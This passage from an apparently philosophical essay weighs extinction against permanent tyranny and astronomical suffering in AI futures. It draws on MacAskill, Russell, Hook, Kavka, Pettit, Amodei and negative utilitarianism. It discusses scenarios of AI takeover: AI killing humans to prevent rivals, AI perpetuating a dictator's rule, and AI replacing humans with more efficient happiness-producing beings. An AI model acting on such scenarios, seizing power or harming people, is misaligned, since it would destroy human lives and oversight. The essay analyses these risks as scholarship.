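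The plan by Scher and colleagues would share control less widely, since its executive council begins with only the United States and China. They acknowledge that rulers could misuse central chip facilities and the tracking of researchers, but reply that the present course is far more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people, with little to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. This is a fair reply to people who would let the race continue, but a weaker one to people who would rather spread less powerful AI widely under lighter rules.

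They also discuss tyranny only briefly. They list AI-enabled police states among the dangers that humanity can probably survive, and call the loss of control to AI greater and more irreversible. But humanity could survive a tyranny without ever recovering from it, and a permanent tyranny would be just as irreversible as losing control to AI. They also suggest that the ban might end once there is a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI. Somebody would have to control that project, so the ban would postpone the question of who owns superintelligence, possibly by decades.

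Much of the enforcement remains to be worked out. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how governments should respond to suspected violations as an open question. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check limits on research, but leaves open which research to forbid. One candidate is research on training AI across scattered computers, because it would make the rest of the agreement harder to verify.

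### What would remain after an AI takeover

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) described a shift among longtermists, who give great moral weight to the very distant future, from working mainly on preventing extinction toward working on extreme concentrations of power. The shift puzzled her because the effects of most actions fade within centuries, whereas extinction would still matter in a trillion years. She thought that even if a dystopia would be just as bad, efforts to prevent extinction have more predictable long-term effects.

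She found some good reasons for the change. AI systems have turned out to understand human intentions better than many expected ten years ago, so a takeover by an AI with wholly alien goals seems less likely. AI has also advanced slowly enough for ambitious people to plan a seizure of power, but perhaps too fast for governments to prepare. In her view, the US government is unusually hostile to AI safety laws and respects the separation of powers less than it used to. She also suspected less respectable causes, such as the appeal of a topic that unites a broad coalition, and remained unsure how far to change her own priorities.

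Ben Millwood, replying to Hutchinson, doubted that extinction is special in the way she supposed, because preventing it this century changes the distant future only if the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there. Otherwise, extinction is only delayed. Those who expect the risk to fall usually think that humanity will be safer once it has spread through space. But ideas and forms of government would spread with the settlers, and the same distances might protect a bad regime from ever being overthrown. Another commenter, Bella, pointed out that concentrated power may also make extinction more likely, since a dictator who relies on AI to stay in power may hand it so much control that an AI takeover succeeds. Someone who cares only about extinction would then have a reason to oppose the concentration of power.

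William MacAskill raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. He estimated a less than 1 percent chance that some event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He argued that in essentially every case where AI disempowers humanity, the AI systems go on to settle space themselves, and that if a man-made plague killed all humans, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable. He estimated a more than 50 percent chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully changes how good the long-term future is. On this view, there will almost certainly be a long-term future, so work on AI safety is mostly about who will guide it.

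MacAskill also thinks that if AI takes over, humans will more likely than not survive beyond 2100, with a probability of perhaps at least 80 percent. Present civilization uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and keeping the species alive would take only a tiny fraction of that. A few AI systems that cared very slightly about having humans around would be enough, whether they were motivated by nostalgia, scientific curiosity or a promise made while gaining power.

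The estimate of less than 1 percent is easy to misread as the chance of human extinction. If AI takeover had a 20 percent chance, and humans died out in a fifth of takeovers, the chance of extinction from that cause alone would be 4 percent. People who object to extinction because it kills eight billion people would not be comforted by the thought that machines will reach other stars.

Several commenters disputed the numbers. Tristan Katz thought there were quite compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result once AI has disempowered humanity. Linch thought it most plausible that either fewer than 5 percent of people would die or more than 95 percent would. MacAskill could still be right that the species would survive, even if nearly everybody died. Jari asked whether the estimate allowed for mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which some biologists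 fear could overwhelm the natural defenses of humans, animals and plants. A disaster on that scale would also make it harder for another intelligent species to evolve.

The argument that keeping humans alive would take few resources also has a gap. Feeding a few million humans might use almost none of a superintelligence's resources, but leaving them free could be risky. Scher and colleagues suggest that an AI might kill humans to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. The first reason is strongest before an AI has secure control of the world, since after that it could prevent rivals without killing anyone. The second fails if even a few powerful systems care enough to protect people from what the others are doing, and nobody yet knows whether any would.

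Even if MacAskill is right that the future will not be empty, it may still be worthless. Yudkowsky's article in TIME describes an AI that does not care about humans or sentient life in general. Such a system could fill the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing, which a utilitarian would consider almost as bad as an empty universe. If our AI successors were conscious and flourishing, a utilitarian might see no great loss beyond the human deaths. People who value the ideal goods would want to know whether the successors did science or made art, and whether they cared about justice.

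Comparing an AI takeover that kills everyone with a permanent human dictatorship therefore requires an estimate of what the AI systems would do afterwards. If the expected value of their future is 0, the dictatorship is less bad whenever L is positive. If it is 0.2, L has to exceed 0.2, unless the eight billion deaths are bad enough in themselves to make up the difference.

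## The view that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction or worse

Many people think a permanent tyranny would be no better than extinction, and some think it would be worse. They put L, the value of a permanent dystopia, at 0 or below. Philosophers developed much of the case for and against this view in the late 1950s, when the choice seemed to be between a risk of nuclear war and a risk of Soviet rule. They weren't considering technology that could keep a regime in power permanently, and this greatly affects how far their arguments apply to a permanent dystopia.

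### Russell, Hook and Jaspers

Early in 1958 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell said that if Moscow refused every reasonable proposal for controlled disarmament, the West should disarm alone, even if communists then came to rule the world. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, attacked him for this in *The New Leader*, a left-wing anti-communist magazine. Russell replied in May, and the two kept arguing there into the summer.

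Russell had detested Soviet communism since the 1920s and didn't pretend that its victory would be tolerable. But he argued that people could recover from it, as they could not from extinction. A communist world might be as great a disaster as the fall of Rome, but people recovered from that. Nobody in western Europe in the year 1000 could have foreseen the Renaissance. Dark ages look permanent to those who live in them, but all of them so far have ended. Russell thought that as long as there were people, they would sooner or later want liberty again.

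If he was right about this, the length of the future makes his case very strong. Three centuries of misery would be less than a millionth of the billion years for which Earth may remain habitable. But the comparison assumes that a nuclear war would kill everyone. In 1983 the philosopher Jeff McMahan noted that most scientists thought this unlikely, though he later added that research on nuclear winter had made extinction look much more probable. If the likely result was a ruined world with survivors, Russell was comparing two outcomes from which humanity might recover.

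Hook gave him a moral answer and a strategic one. The moral answer was that people who will do anything to stay alive will end up betraying everything else they care about. Hook (1962) later said the stakes were people's freedom to choose their own way of life, to be different, and "to say 'no' to tyranny". He also thought that surrender would mock those who had died fighting Hitler. They could fairly ask why anyone had expected them to die resisting evils that others now found bearable.

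McMahan has a good reply to this appeal to sacrifice. Someone who risks his life for his country usually assumes that other people will survive to enjoy what he may die for. His willingness to die doesn't show that he would sacrifice everyone, including generations not yet born.

The strategic answer was that the West had options other than nuclear war and surrender. Hook called it "patently absurd" to think otherwise, since the West had so far avoided both under the balance of terror. Even if it surrendered, the West could end up "both Red and Dead". This was plausible because communist states might still have fought a nuclear war with each other, and Soviet and Chinese troops did fight on their common border in 1969.

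Hook could accept some risk of war because he thought firmness gave the best chance of avoiding both communist rule and extinction. So he didn't need to believe that communist rule would be the worse of the two. His position is much weaker than "better dead than red", the view people often attribute to him.

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers compared the two evils more directly in his 1958 book on the atom bomb, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*. Andren, writing in the journal *Existenz*, recounts that Jaspers stressed humanity's new ability to exterminate itself. Jaspers thought the only comparable danger was totalitarian rule, because it could take away a life worth living. He wouldn't accept either danger to escape the other, and he believed that only a radical change in how people think and live could avert both. That gives little guidance to a government choosing a policy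 in the near term, but it puts tyranny and extinction in the same class, as Bostrom and Ord did half a century later.

McMahan raises a problem for anyone who would choose destruction for the sake of liberty. People who would rather die than live under foreign domination could still choose death for themselves, but a nuclear war would also kill those who would rather live. He points to Russell for a similar thought. The argument is weaker for a regime with total surveillance, which might prevent suicide too, and for digital minds, which might have no way of switching themselves off.

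### What the Soviet collapse showed

The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without a nuclear war, 33 years after the exchange in *The New Leader*. This outcome supports each side less clearly than it seems to. Russell's defenders can say that the tyranny passed, as he said tyrannies do, and Hook's can say that deterrence worked.

The West never disarmed, so nobody tested Russell's policy. The regime that fell had richer and freer rivals, which put pressure on its budget and gave its citizens something to compare it with. Hook had argued in 1962 that such rivals matter, because the underground movements against Hitler depended on countries that were still free or still hostile to him. Under a communist world government, he argued, there would be no such countries. The government would organize its own underground to help it destroy the real one. It could also threaten to obliterate any community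 that sheltered rebels, and people there would hear the same argument that would have persuaded the West to disarm, that resistance makes no sense because no one could survive it.

This is Hook's best reply to Russell. The dark ages Russell cited were regional. When Rome fell in the west, Constantinople and China carried on, and western Europeans later learned much from outsiders. A single world government would leave no outsiders to learn from or flee to. Hook's argument is close to the modern one about lock-in if AI systems that read every message replace the informers.

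The peaceful ending is only weak evidence for deterrence. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 2 percent every year, the world would have had about an even chance of avoiding one from 1958 to 1991. Hook's policy may have been sound, or it may have been reckless and succeeded by luck.

The Soviet collapse counts against the idea that totalitarian rule is permanent by nature. It also suggests that temporary tyranny is better than extinction. Hundreds of millions of people lived through Soviet rule, and many of them or their children later lived in freer countries. Very few would say that a war that killed them all in 1958 would have been better. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction can agree, because they object to the permanence.

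### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

Neither Russell nor Hook could put reliable numbers on the risks. In 1980 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka tried to say how a superpower should choose without them. It would face a smaller risk of the graver disaster, nuclear war, if it kept its nuclear weapons, and a larger risk of the lesser disaster, domination by its rival, if it gave them up. Calculating expected value requires probabilities and values that nobody has. Under another well-known rule, maximin, people choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Because this rule ignores probability, a superpower following it would disarm if that removed all risk of war, even if keeping its weapons carried only a one in a million chance of war and disarming made domination certain.

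Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle instead. As McMahan sets it out, the principle applies to someone who can rank disasters by severity and likelihood but has no reliable figures for either. This person should choose the option that minimizes the probability of any disaster occurring. Kavka concluded that a superpower could permissibly keep its weapons, even though this made the worse of the two disasters more likely.

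McMahan noticed that knowing which of the main risks is larger isn't enough to apply the principle. Kavka assumed that war under deterrence was less likely than domination under disarmament. But deterrence also carries some risk of domination, and disarmament some risk of war. Suppose deterrence has a 10 percent risk of war and a 4 percent risk of domination, while disarmament has a 12 percent risk of domination and a 1 percent risk of war. Kavka's assumption is true, since 10 is less than 12. Yet the total risk of disaster is 14 percent under deterrence and 13 percent under disarmament, so the principle favors disarming.

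The principle runs into a deeper problem when one disaster is much worse than the other. Suppose two policies for AI carry these invented risks:

| | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Policy B | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |

The principle favors A. Someone with an L of 0 should agree, because they think the two disasters are equally bad and A makes disaster less likely. For someone with an L of −10, however, A has an expected value of 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66 and B has one of 0.945 − 0.05 = 0.895, so B is clearly better. The break-even point is an L of −0.6.

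Counting disasters without weighing them has the same effect as treating them as equally bad. When the disasters are extinction and permanent tyranny, Kavka's principle amounts to Bostrom's maxipok and has the same weakness.

A defender of Kavka could correctly say that somebody who knows L is −10 has more information than the principle assumes. But people usually know less than an exact value and more than the principle assumes. They might have no idea whether tyranny would be 5 or 50 times as great a loss as extinction and still be sure that it would be more than twice as great. It would be odd to ignore that knowledge just because it is imprecise.

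Kavka allowed an exception for cases where nuclear war was highly probable under deterrence. Avoiding disaster would then be "a rather forlorn hope," he conceded, and making it less terrible would matter more. People who think advanced AI will almost certainly end badly are in that situation, so they need to decide which bad ending is worst. Conversely, McMahan conceded that if disarmament would make Soviet domination almost certain, it might be rational to keep the weapons and preserve some chance of escaping both evils. The principle is most useful when neither disaster is almost certain, particularly to someone who can't tell whether extinction or permanent tyranny would be worse and only wants to avoid both.

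### A lost future with victims in it

Russell's argument fails if a tyranny is permanent, and modern writers start from that possibility. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world with its civilization intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, he described one version, "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and forces people into extremely constrained lives. He admitted that this might sound technologically impossible but thought that present trends would not have to change much to make it possible.

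The simplest argument that permanent tyranny is at least as bad as extinction is that it loses the same future and also adds new victims in every generation. Tyranny then seems worse than extinction by however much those victims suffer.

This argument depends on a very demanding sense of permanence. Ord told Fitch that if humanity lasts as long as a typical species, it has about a million years left. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling in each century would have about an even chance of being gone within 7,000 years, when more than 99 percent of the million years would still lie ahead. For an even chance of lasting the whole time, its chance of falling would have to stay below about 0.007 percent per century. 80,000 Hours attempts to show how a regime could achieve this with a scenario in which an AI system goes on enforcing a dictator's goals long after his death. Unless a regime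 has some such means of lasting, Russell's point still has force.

The claim about added victims is also less straightforward than it looks, as McMahan explains using an observation of Parfit's. If the Soviets had come to dominate the world, different people would have met and married, and even the same couples would have conceived different children. After enough generations, nobody alive would have existed without Soviet domination. If their lives were worth living, they couldn't say it had made them worse off.

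McMahan still thought there was a reason to spare future people from domination, but only the impersonal reason that a world where people live freely is better than one where they don't. He argued that, from this point of view, it must matter more that there are future people with lives worth living than that they are free of domination. He added that Soviet rule couldn't be expected to last forever. That last point doesn't apply to a permanent regime, but the rest of his argument does. For most generations, then, the lives of the regime's subjects make the outcome worse than extinction only if they are so bad that it would have been better for those people not to exist. The exception is the people alive at the takeover, who lose the free lives they would have had.

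### Whether the subjects' lives would be worth living

McMahan thought that most people living under Soviet domination found their lives worth living, and that most people in the West would have too. But a regime can be worse than nothing overall even if most of its subjects have lives worth living. Suppose a flourishing life is worth 1, and 95 percent of the subjects lead dull and frightened lives worth 0.1 each. The regime keeps the other 5 percent in camps, where their lives are worth −5. The average is then 0.095 − 0.25, or about −0.16, and L is negative if the population is about as large as it would have been in a flourishing world. People who give absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering would not average these values, and for them the camps alone could make the regime worse than nothing.

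The result depends heavily on how the regime behaves. If the camps held 2 percent of the population instead of 5, the average would be almost exactly zero, and if they held 1 percent, the regime would be slightly better than extinction. We can't infer which figure to expect from the fact that the regime is permanent. A ruler who can detect every plot before it starts might need less terror than Stalin did, and he would have no use for forced labor if machines did the work. But then he would not need his subjects to be healthy, educated or even alive, so he would have fewer practical reasons to treat them decently.

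People who say that life under tyranny wouldn't be worth living often have the worst historical cases in mind, such as Auschwitz or Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. They may well be right about those cases. Their judgment would justify a negative L for a tyranny that was like those cases for most people most of the time, but not for every permanent tyranny. Even so, a small chance of an exceptionally cruel regime could be enough to make L negative.

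### Domination without misery

Some people would reject even a comfortable tyranny. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known modern account of why in *Republicanism* (1997), which revives an idea of freedom from Rome and the Italian city-states. On his account, people are unfree when somebody can interfere in their choices at will, without having to answer to them, even if he never does. Pettit calls this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may go years without a beating or even an order, but he still lives by his master's permission and has to watch his master's mood. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, he would be free for as long as the kindness lasted, but Pettit thinks he isn't free at all.

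A world ruler who kept everyone rich and amused would be a master of this kind. According to an EA Forum entry, Ord sorts dystopias by whether none, some, or most of the people living under them want them. A contented tyranny could be in the last group. Its popularity may not be a reason to leave it alone, because the ruler could have used AI tutors and companions to make people want what he gave them. On Pettit's account, the regime is wrong even if the ruler never has to punish anybody, because his subjects have no way to refuse him and, if the regime is permanent, neither will their descendants.

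It is much harder to show from this that comfortable domination is as bad as extinction. Slaves, colonial subjects and wives without legal rights have lived under domination throughout history, and few people conclude that it would have been better if they had never lived. Those who fought back mostly wanted better lives rather than an end to human life. Extinction wouldn't free anyone either. Domination may be a grave wrong, which would be a strong reason to prefer a free world, but it makes L negative only if it outweighs everything good in the lives of the people under it.

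A defender of this view might answer that the slaves of the past could at least hope their grandchildren would be free, and that a permanent tyranny would rule this out. This does make permanent tyranny worse, but whether it becomes worse than extinction depends on how much someone values freedom compared with friendship, love, knowledge and the other goods that people might still have. Someone who values freedom very highly could lower a comfortable tyranny's L from 0.7 to 0.2 and still prefer it to extinction.

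Pettit thinks people need a state strong enough to protect them from private masters, such as abusive employers, and enough control over that state to stop it from becoming a master itself. An agency with the power to shut down dangerous AI systems could protect the public from domination by an AI company, but it could also dominate the people subject to its decisions if they had no effective way to challenge those decisions.

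### How the fear of tyranny supports opposite policies

Some people who fear permanent tyranny conclude that no one should hold decisive power, however good their intentions. This is largely why Forethought tentatively prefers several AGI projects to one. Rulers change their minds and eventually hand over to successors, so the good intentions they started with may not last. Ord told Fitch that even institutions meant to prevent catastrophe pose a risk of this kind. If they take to heart that humanity must not fail even once, they may overreach and diminish humanity's potential in a different way, without anyone noticing.

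Others are more afraid that an autocracy will gain decisive power first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) for an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. At best, he thought, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently holding the upper hand.

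An eternal 1991 would also be a form of lock-in, but the hope is that it would lock in governments that voters can still remove, so people could keep correcting their mistakes. Amodei gives more attention to how this could fail in his second long essay on the subject, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He still wants democracies to use AI for national defense in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he rejects using it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. He also lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse AI. He runs one of the companies that would build the coalition's AI, so he has an interest in the policy, though that doesn't make him wrong.

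A strong aversion to tyranny can justify a dangerous race. Suppose that without a democratic lead there is a 6 percent chance that an autocracy locks in its rule and a 1 percent chance that a democratic government or a company does so. With a lead, the chances become 2 percent and 3 percent, but rushing to get it adds three percentage points to the risk of extinction. The total risk of permanent tyranny falls from 7 percent to 5 percent. For someone with an L of 0, the race isn't worth it, because they gain 0.02 and lose 0.03. Someone with an L of −10 gains 0.22 from the lower risk of tyranny and loses the same 0.03, so they should support the race.

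If the lead instead raised the risk of tyranny at home to 6 percent, the total would be 8 percent. The person with an L of −10 should then oppose the race more strongly than the person with an L of 0, because they would lose 0.14 rather than 0.04. Two people with the same extreme fear of tyranny can therefore disagree about the race because only one of them trusts the leading democracies to restrain themselves. Hook could largely take that restraint for granted in 1962, because nuclear weapons are of little use for governing one's own citizens, whereas an AI system that can find spies and saboteurs abroad can also find journalists and organizers at home.

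## The view that extreme suffering is worse than extinction

Some people would consider the tyranny with prison camps worse than an empty world, however few prisoners it held, because they don't think the tolerable lives outside the camps could make up for the prisoners' misery. This is one version of suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. These views differ greatly in how much priority they give to preventing suffering, and only some of them consider a mild dystopia worse than extinction.

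### How much extra weight suffering gets

Let H be the total happiness in a world and S the total suffering, measured so that one unit of happiness just makes up for one unit of suffering within a person's own life. Classical utilitarianism values the world at H − S. Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) distinguishes four ways of giving suffering more weight than classical utilitarianism does.

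Absolute negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so it values a world at −S, where S is the world's suffering. On the lexical version, the happier of two worlds with equal suffering is better, but no amount of happiness makes up for any extra suffering. On the threshold version, happiness and suffering trade off normally until suffering reaches a certain point, beyond which no amount of happiness can outweigh it. That point may be a total amount of suffering or an intensity, such as the pain of severe torture. The weighted version values a world at H − kS, where H is its happiness and k is greater than 1. If k is 10, it takes ten units of happiness to offset one unit of suffering.

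Another view in this family is the Asymmetry, which DiGiovanni states as the view that creating someone whose life has more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating someone whose life has more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. If w is a new person's lifetime happiness minus their suffering, creating them adds w to the world's value when w is negative and nothing otherwise. The Asymmetry does not imply that relieving the suffering of people who already exist matters more than making them happier.

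We can compare these views using invented numbers for three possible worlds whose inhabitants have yet to be born. The first world is empty and scores 0 on every view. The second is a mild dystopia with an H of 60 and an S of 20, where everyone's life has more good than bad and nobody suffers extremely. The third is a cruel dystopia with an H of 90 and an S of 60. Most of its subjects live tolerably, but the regime tortures a minority whose lives add up to −20.

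| View | Value of a world | Mild dystopia | Cruel dystopia | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | H − S | 40 | 30 | Mild, cruel, empty |
| Weighted, k = 2 | H − 2S | 20 | −30 | Mild, empty, cruel |
| Weighted, k = 10 | H − 10S | −140 | −510 | Empty, mild, cruel |
| Threshold (intensity) | H − S, unless anyone suffers past the threshold | 40 | Below any number | Mild, empty, cruel |
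| Asymmetry | Sum of all lives below zero | 0 | −20 | Mild and empty tie, then cruel |
| Absolute | −S | −20 | −60 | Empty, mild, cruel |
| Lexical | Compare S first, then H | No single number | No single number | Empty, mild, cruel |

On every view except the classical one, the cruel dystopia is worse than the empty world. Those views differ on the mild dystopia, which is worse than the empty world on the weighted view when k is greater than 3.

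Someone with a weighted view can still use the earlier calculations about concentration and diffusion, usually with a lower value of L. The absolute and lexical views don't fit those calculations, because they rank even a flourishing future below an empty one if one person in it feels a minor pain, such as a stubbed toe. If the threshold view gives the cruel dystopia a value below any finite number, then a one in a billion difference between two policies in the chance of extreme suffering outweighs any difference in the chance of extinction. A large future would almost certainly contain some agony from burns or disease, so the strictest threshold views rank extinction above nearly every realistic future.

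### The case for making s-risks a priority

Even if extreme suffering is worse than extinction, it remains open how likely each outcome is and whether anyone can prevent it. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, bases the case for working on s-risks on three premises: people should focus on the long-term future, they should give priority to avoiding severe suffering, and the most effective way to avoid it is to prevent particularly bad outcomes. Only the second might depend on a moral view about suffering, and Baumann allows that it could have empirical grounds instead. In a book that DiGiovanni cites, Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, suggests one such ground, which is that a given amount of effort may do more to reduce severe suffering than to create good.

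David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the case in their 2016 essay on astronomical suffering from the Center on Long-Term Risk. They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets are utopias, many contain a mixture of happiness and serious suffering, and some contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Buying more tickets is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the buyer's "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness it takes to outweigh a unit of suffering (k on the weighted view).

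Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists privately put the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor thought this far too high, though they expected more happiness than suffering, plausibly by quite a wide margin. Someone with a k of 100 should welcome humanity's survival if the ratio is a million to one and regret it if the ratio is ten to one. Whether to welcome survival therefore depends heavily on a forecast for which there is very little evidence.

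Althaus and Gloor give several reasons to expect a lower ratio. People avoid thinking about horrors, technology has so far been bad for farmed animals, and things could go wrong in many separate ways. If there were twenty independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent. They acknowledge that happiness could also arise by accident in many ways, but reply that the arrangements of matter people would value are probably rarer than those involving strong suffering. They add that anyone who gives suffering even somewhat more weight than happiness should expect the risks to outweigh the benefits. The first reply is little more than a guess, but the second is sound if unintended happiness and suffering are about equally likely.

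Brian Tomasik gives a gloomier forecast in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he first wrote in 2011. He estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate leaves out happiness, so a classical utilitarian could accept it and still want humanity to spread. His main reason is that life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of the light from their stars, and a civilization that captured the rest could run many orders of magnitude more computation. Unless very little of that computation involved suffering, total suffering would rise, even if the colonists also rescued every suffering animal they found on other worlds.

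DiGiovanni defends the third premise, about worst cases, by arguing that shifting from one of the worst futures to a typical one could prevent far more suffering than shifting from a typical future to one with none. Suppose a typical future contains 1 unit of suffering and the worst case, which has a 1 percent chance, contains 1,000. The worst case then contributes 10 units to expected suffering and the typical case about 1. If the worst case had only a one in a million chance, it would contribute just 0.001 units. People who care about suffering should then work on its ordinary causes instead.

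Nobody knows how likely outcomes worse than extinction are. 80,000 Hours guesses that they are much less likely than extinction, but adds that this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on these risks. In a 2017 talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk claimed that s-risks, or risks of suffering on a huge scale, are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. It argued that they require only superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can suffer, and that people who worry about AI already take both seriously. Those two conditions make s-risks possible, but they don't make them nearly as likely as extinction, because the AI would also have to create suffering minds on a huge scale. The Center also warned in the talk against prioritizing a risk just because it is the worst one.

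### When classical utilitarians agree

A classical utilitarian also ranks a future below extinction if it contains more suffering than happiness. The views disagree about some futures that contain more happiness than suffering. The 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If the two are equally intense, the classical view gives this universe a value of 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5, while a weighted view ranks it below extinction when k is greater than 3. For the earlier future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, k would have to exceed ten billion. Someone with a threshold view might still rank that future below extinction.

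Even the present world might fail the classical utilitarian test if animals count. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) cites two experts who scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. F. Bailey Norwood, an agricultural economist, and Sara Shields, an animal welfare specialist, respectively gave caged hens −8 and −7, beef cattle 6 and 2, and chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. Their scores for meat chickens differ by more than half the scale, so the totals depend heavily on which expert one trusts. But a classical utilitarian who sided with Shields and gave much weight to a chicken's suffering could easily conclude that a future full of factory farms was worse than an empty one.

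Which risk deserves more effort depends on both the moral weight of suffering and the likelihood of the worst futures. Suppose a flourishing future without suffering is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and the worst future contains as much suffering as the flourishing one contains happiness. If extinction has a 10 percent chance and the worst future a 0.1 percent chance, halving the risk of extinction gains 0.05 however much weight one gives suffering, assuming a flourishing future takes its place. For a classical utilitarian, halving the risk of the worst future gains only 0.001, because the future improves from −1 to 1 in one case out of 2,000. For someone with a k of 100, who gives suffering 100 times as much weight, the future improves from −100 to 1 in that case, so the gain is about 0.05, the same as for halving the risk of extinction. Classical utilitarians would also prefer to work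 on s-risks if halving them were more than fifty times easier than halving the risk of extinction.

### The world-destruction objection

The best-known objection to these views is that they would make it right to kill everyone. As Knutsson recounts, Ingemar Hedenius raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own moral theory, which held that no good could make up for some evils. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) raised it in English in reply to Karl Popper, who had written in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that ethics should demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, people will certainly suffer at least a little before they die naturally. Popper's principle therefore seems to make it the ruler's duty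 to kill everyone, which Smart thought plainly wicked.

Popper had two other principles, which Smart summarized as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a "benevolent world-exploder" would presumably violate both. Smart answered that they are not basic in the way the principle about suffering is. Even a kindly tyranny is bad, he argued, because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if the world had been destroyed. Ord recounts that Popper later replied that he had never meant minimizing suffering as a test of right action, only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. On this account, Smart's argument refutes a theory that Popper did not hold. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique* of Ord's essay disputes his account of both negative utilitarianism and Popper's moral and political views.

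The objection applies directly to the absolute and lexical views. It applies to a weighted view only if future suffering, multiplied by k, exceeds future happiness, and to a threshold view only if somebody would otherwise suffer past the threshold. Under the Asymmetry, killing everyone takes happiness away from people who exist, but the happy lives it prevents do not count against it, so the ruler's choice would depend on how many miserable lives were still to come.

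All of this assumes consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best results. Someone can think an empty world is better than a cruel dystopia and still think it wrong to kill people to empty it, just as someone can think that taking a patient's organs would do more good and still refuse to take them. Many people who rank extreme suffering below extinction probably hold a view like this, which Smart's example of the ruler doesn't refute.

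Knutsson argues that the objection gives consequentialists no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. Suppose a ruler could painlessly kill everyone in a world with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and replace them with new beings who had 300 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. Classical utilitarianism requires the killing if the ruler has no better option, because happiness minus suffering would rise from 90 to 250. Negative utilitarianism forbids it, because suffering would rise. Classical utilitarianism would also require someone to kill the happy inhabitants of a paradise to make room for slightly happier ones.

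Advanced AI makes this less fanciful. Knutsson notes that an AI with something like classical utilitarian values might use humans as raw material for beings that produce happiness more efficiently. He quotes the utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who wrote warmly of humanity stepping aside for its successors and of a starry sky where each light is "a blissful robot". Tännsjö may have meant only a gradual and peaceful replacement, but his theory supports a violent one if it would produce more happiness overall.

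Knutsson goes further and argues that the killings classical utilitarianism would justify are more objectionable than those negative utilitarianism would. He says killing to prevent harm is among the least objectionable kinds, as when someone euthanizes a sick animal or shoots an attacker. Neither example is much like Smart's case, in which the victims are not attacking anyone and most of them want to live. Knutsson's narrower conclusion, that the two theories share a defect, is more convincing. According to a reply from the Center for Reducing Suffering, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has argued against negative utilitarianism, also acknowledges that many common objections to it have counterparts for the classical theory. But sharing a defect with a rival does not make a theory true, and people who reject both theories can still use Smart's argument against both.

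### Trade-offs that everyone wants

Ord also raises objections that involve no killing. He imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, whose inhabitants are about to lose everything but the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. On the absolute view, the loss doesn't matter, because S is 0 either way. On the lexical view, the loss matters, but if one inhabitant is about to prick a thumb on a rose thorn, everyone must be reduced to muzak and potatoes if that would prevent the prick. These cases make both views very hard to believe. A defender can answer only by denying that the lost joy was worth anything.

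Knutsson does deny it. In his 2019 paper he claims that no experience has ever been better than neutral, and that when he examines his own best moments he finds mostly relief. If he is right, H is always 0 and the utopia contained nothing good that could be lost. He allows that other people describe their experiences differently and says that part of the disagreement is about what to call positive. Few people who have fallen in love or laughed until they cried will accept that those experiences were no better than neutral. Knutsson (2016) also complains that Ord makes strong claims without directing readers to published work that challenges them.

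The weighted view avoids the muzak and thorn problems but handles ordinary trade-offs badly. People go to the gym or sprint for a bus because they think the result is worth the discomfort. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. With suffering weighted three times as heavily as happiness (k = 3), each trade is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so someone would be obliged to stop them all from making it, even though it makes each of them better off.

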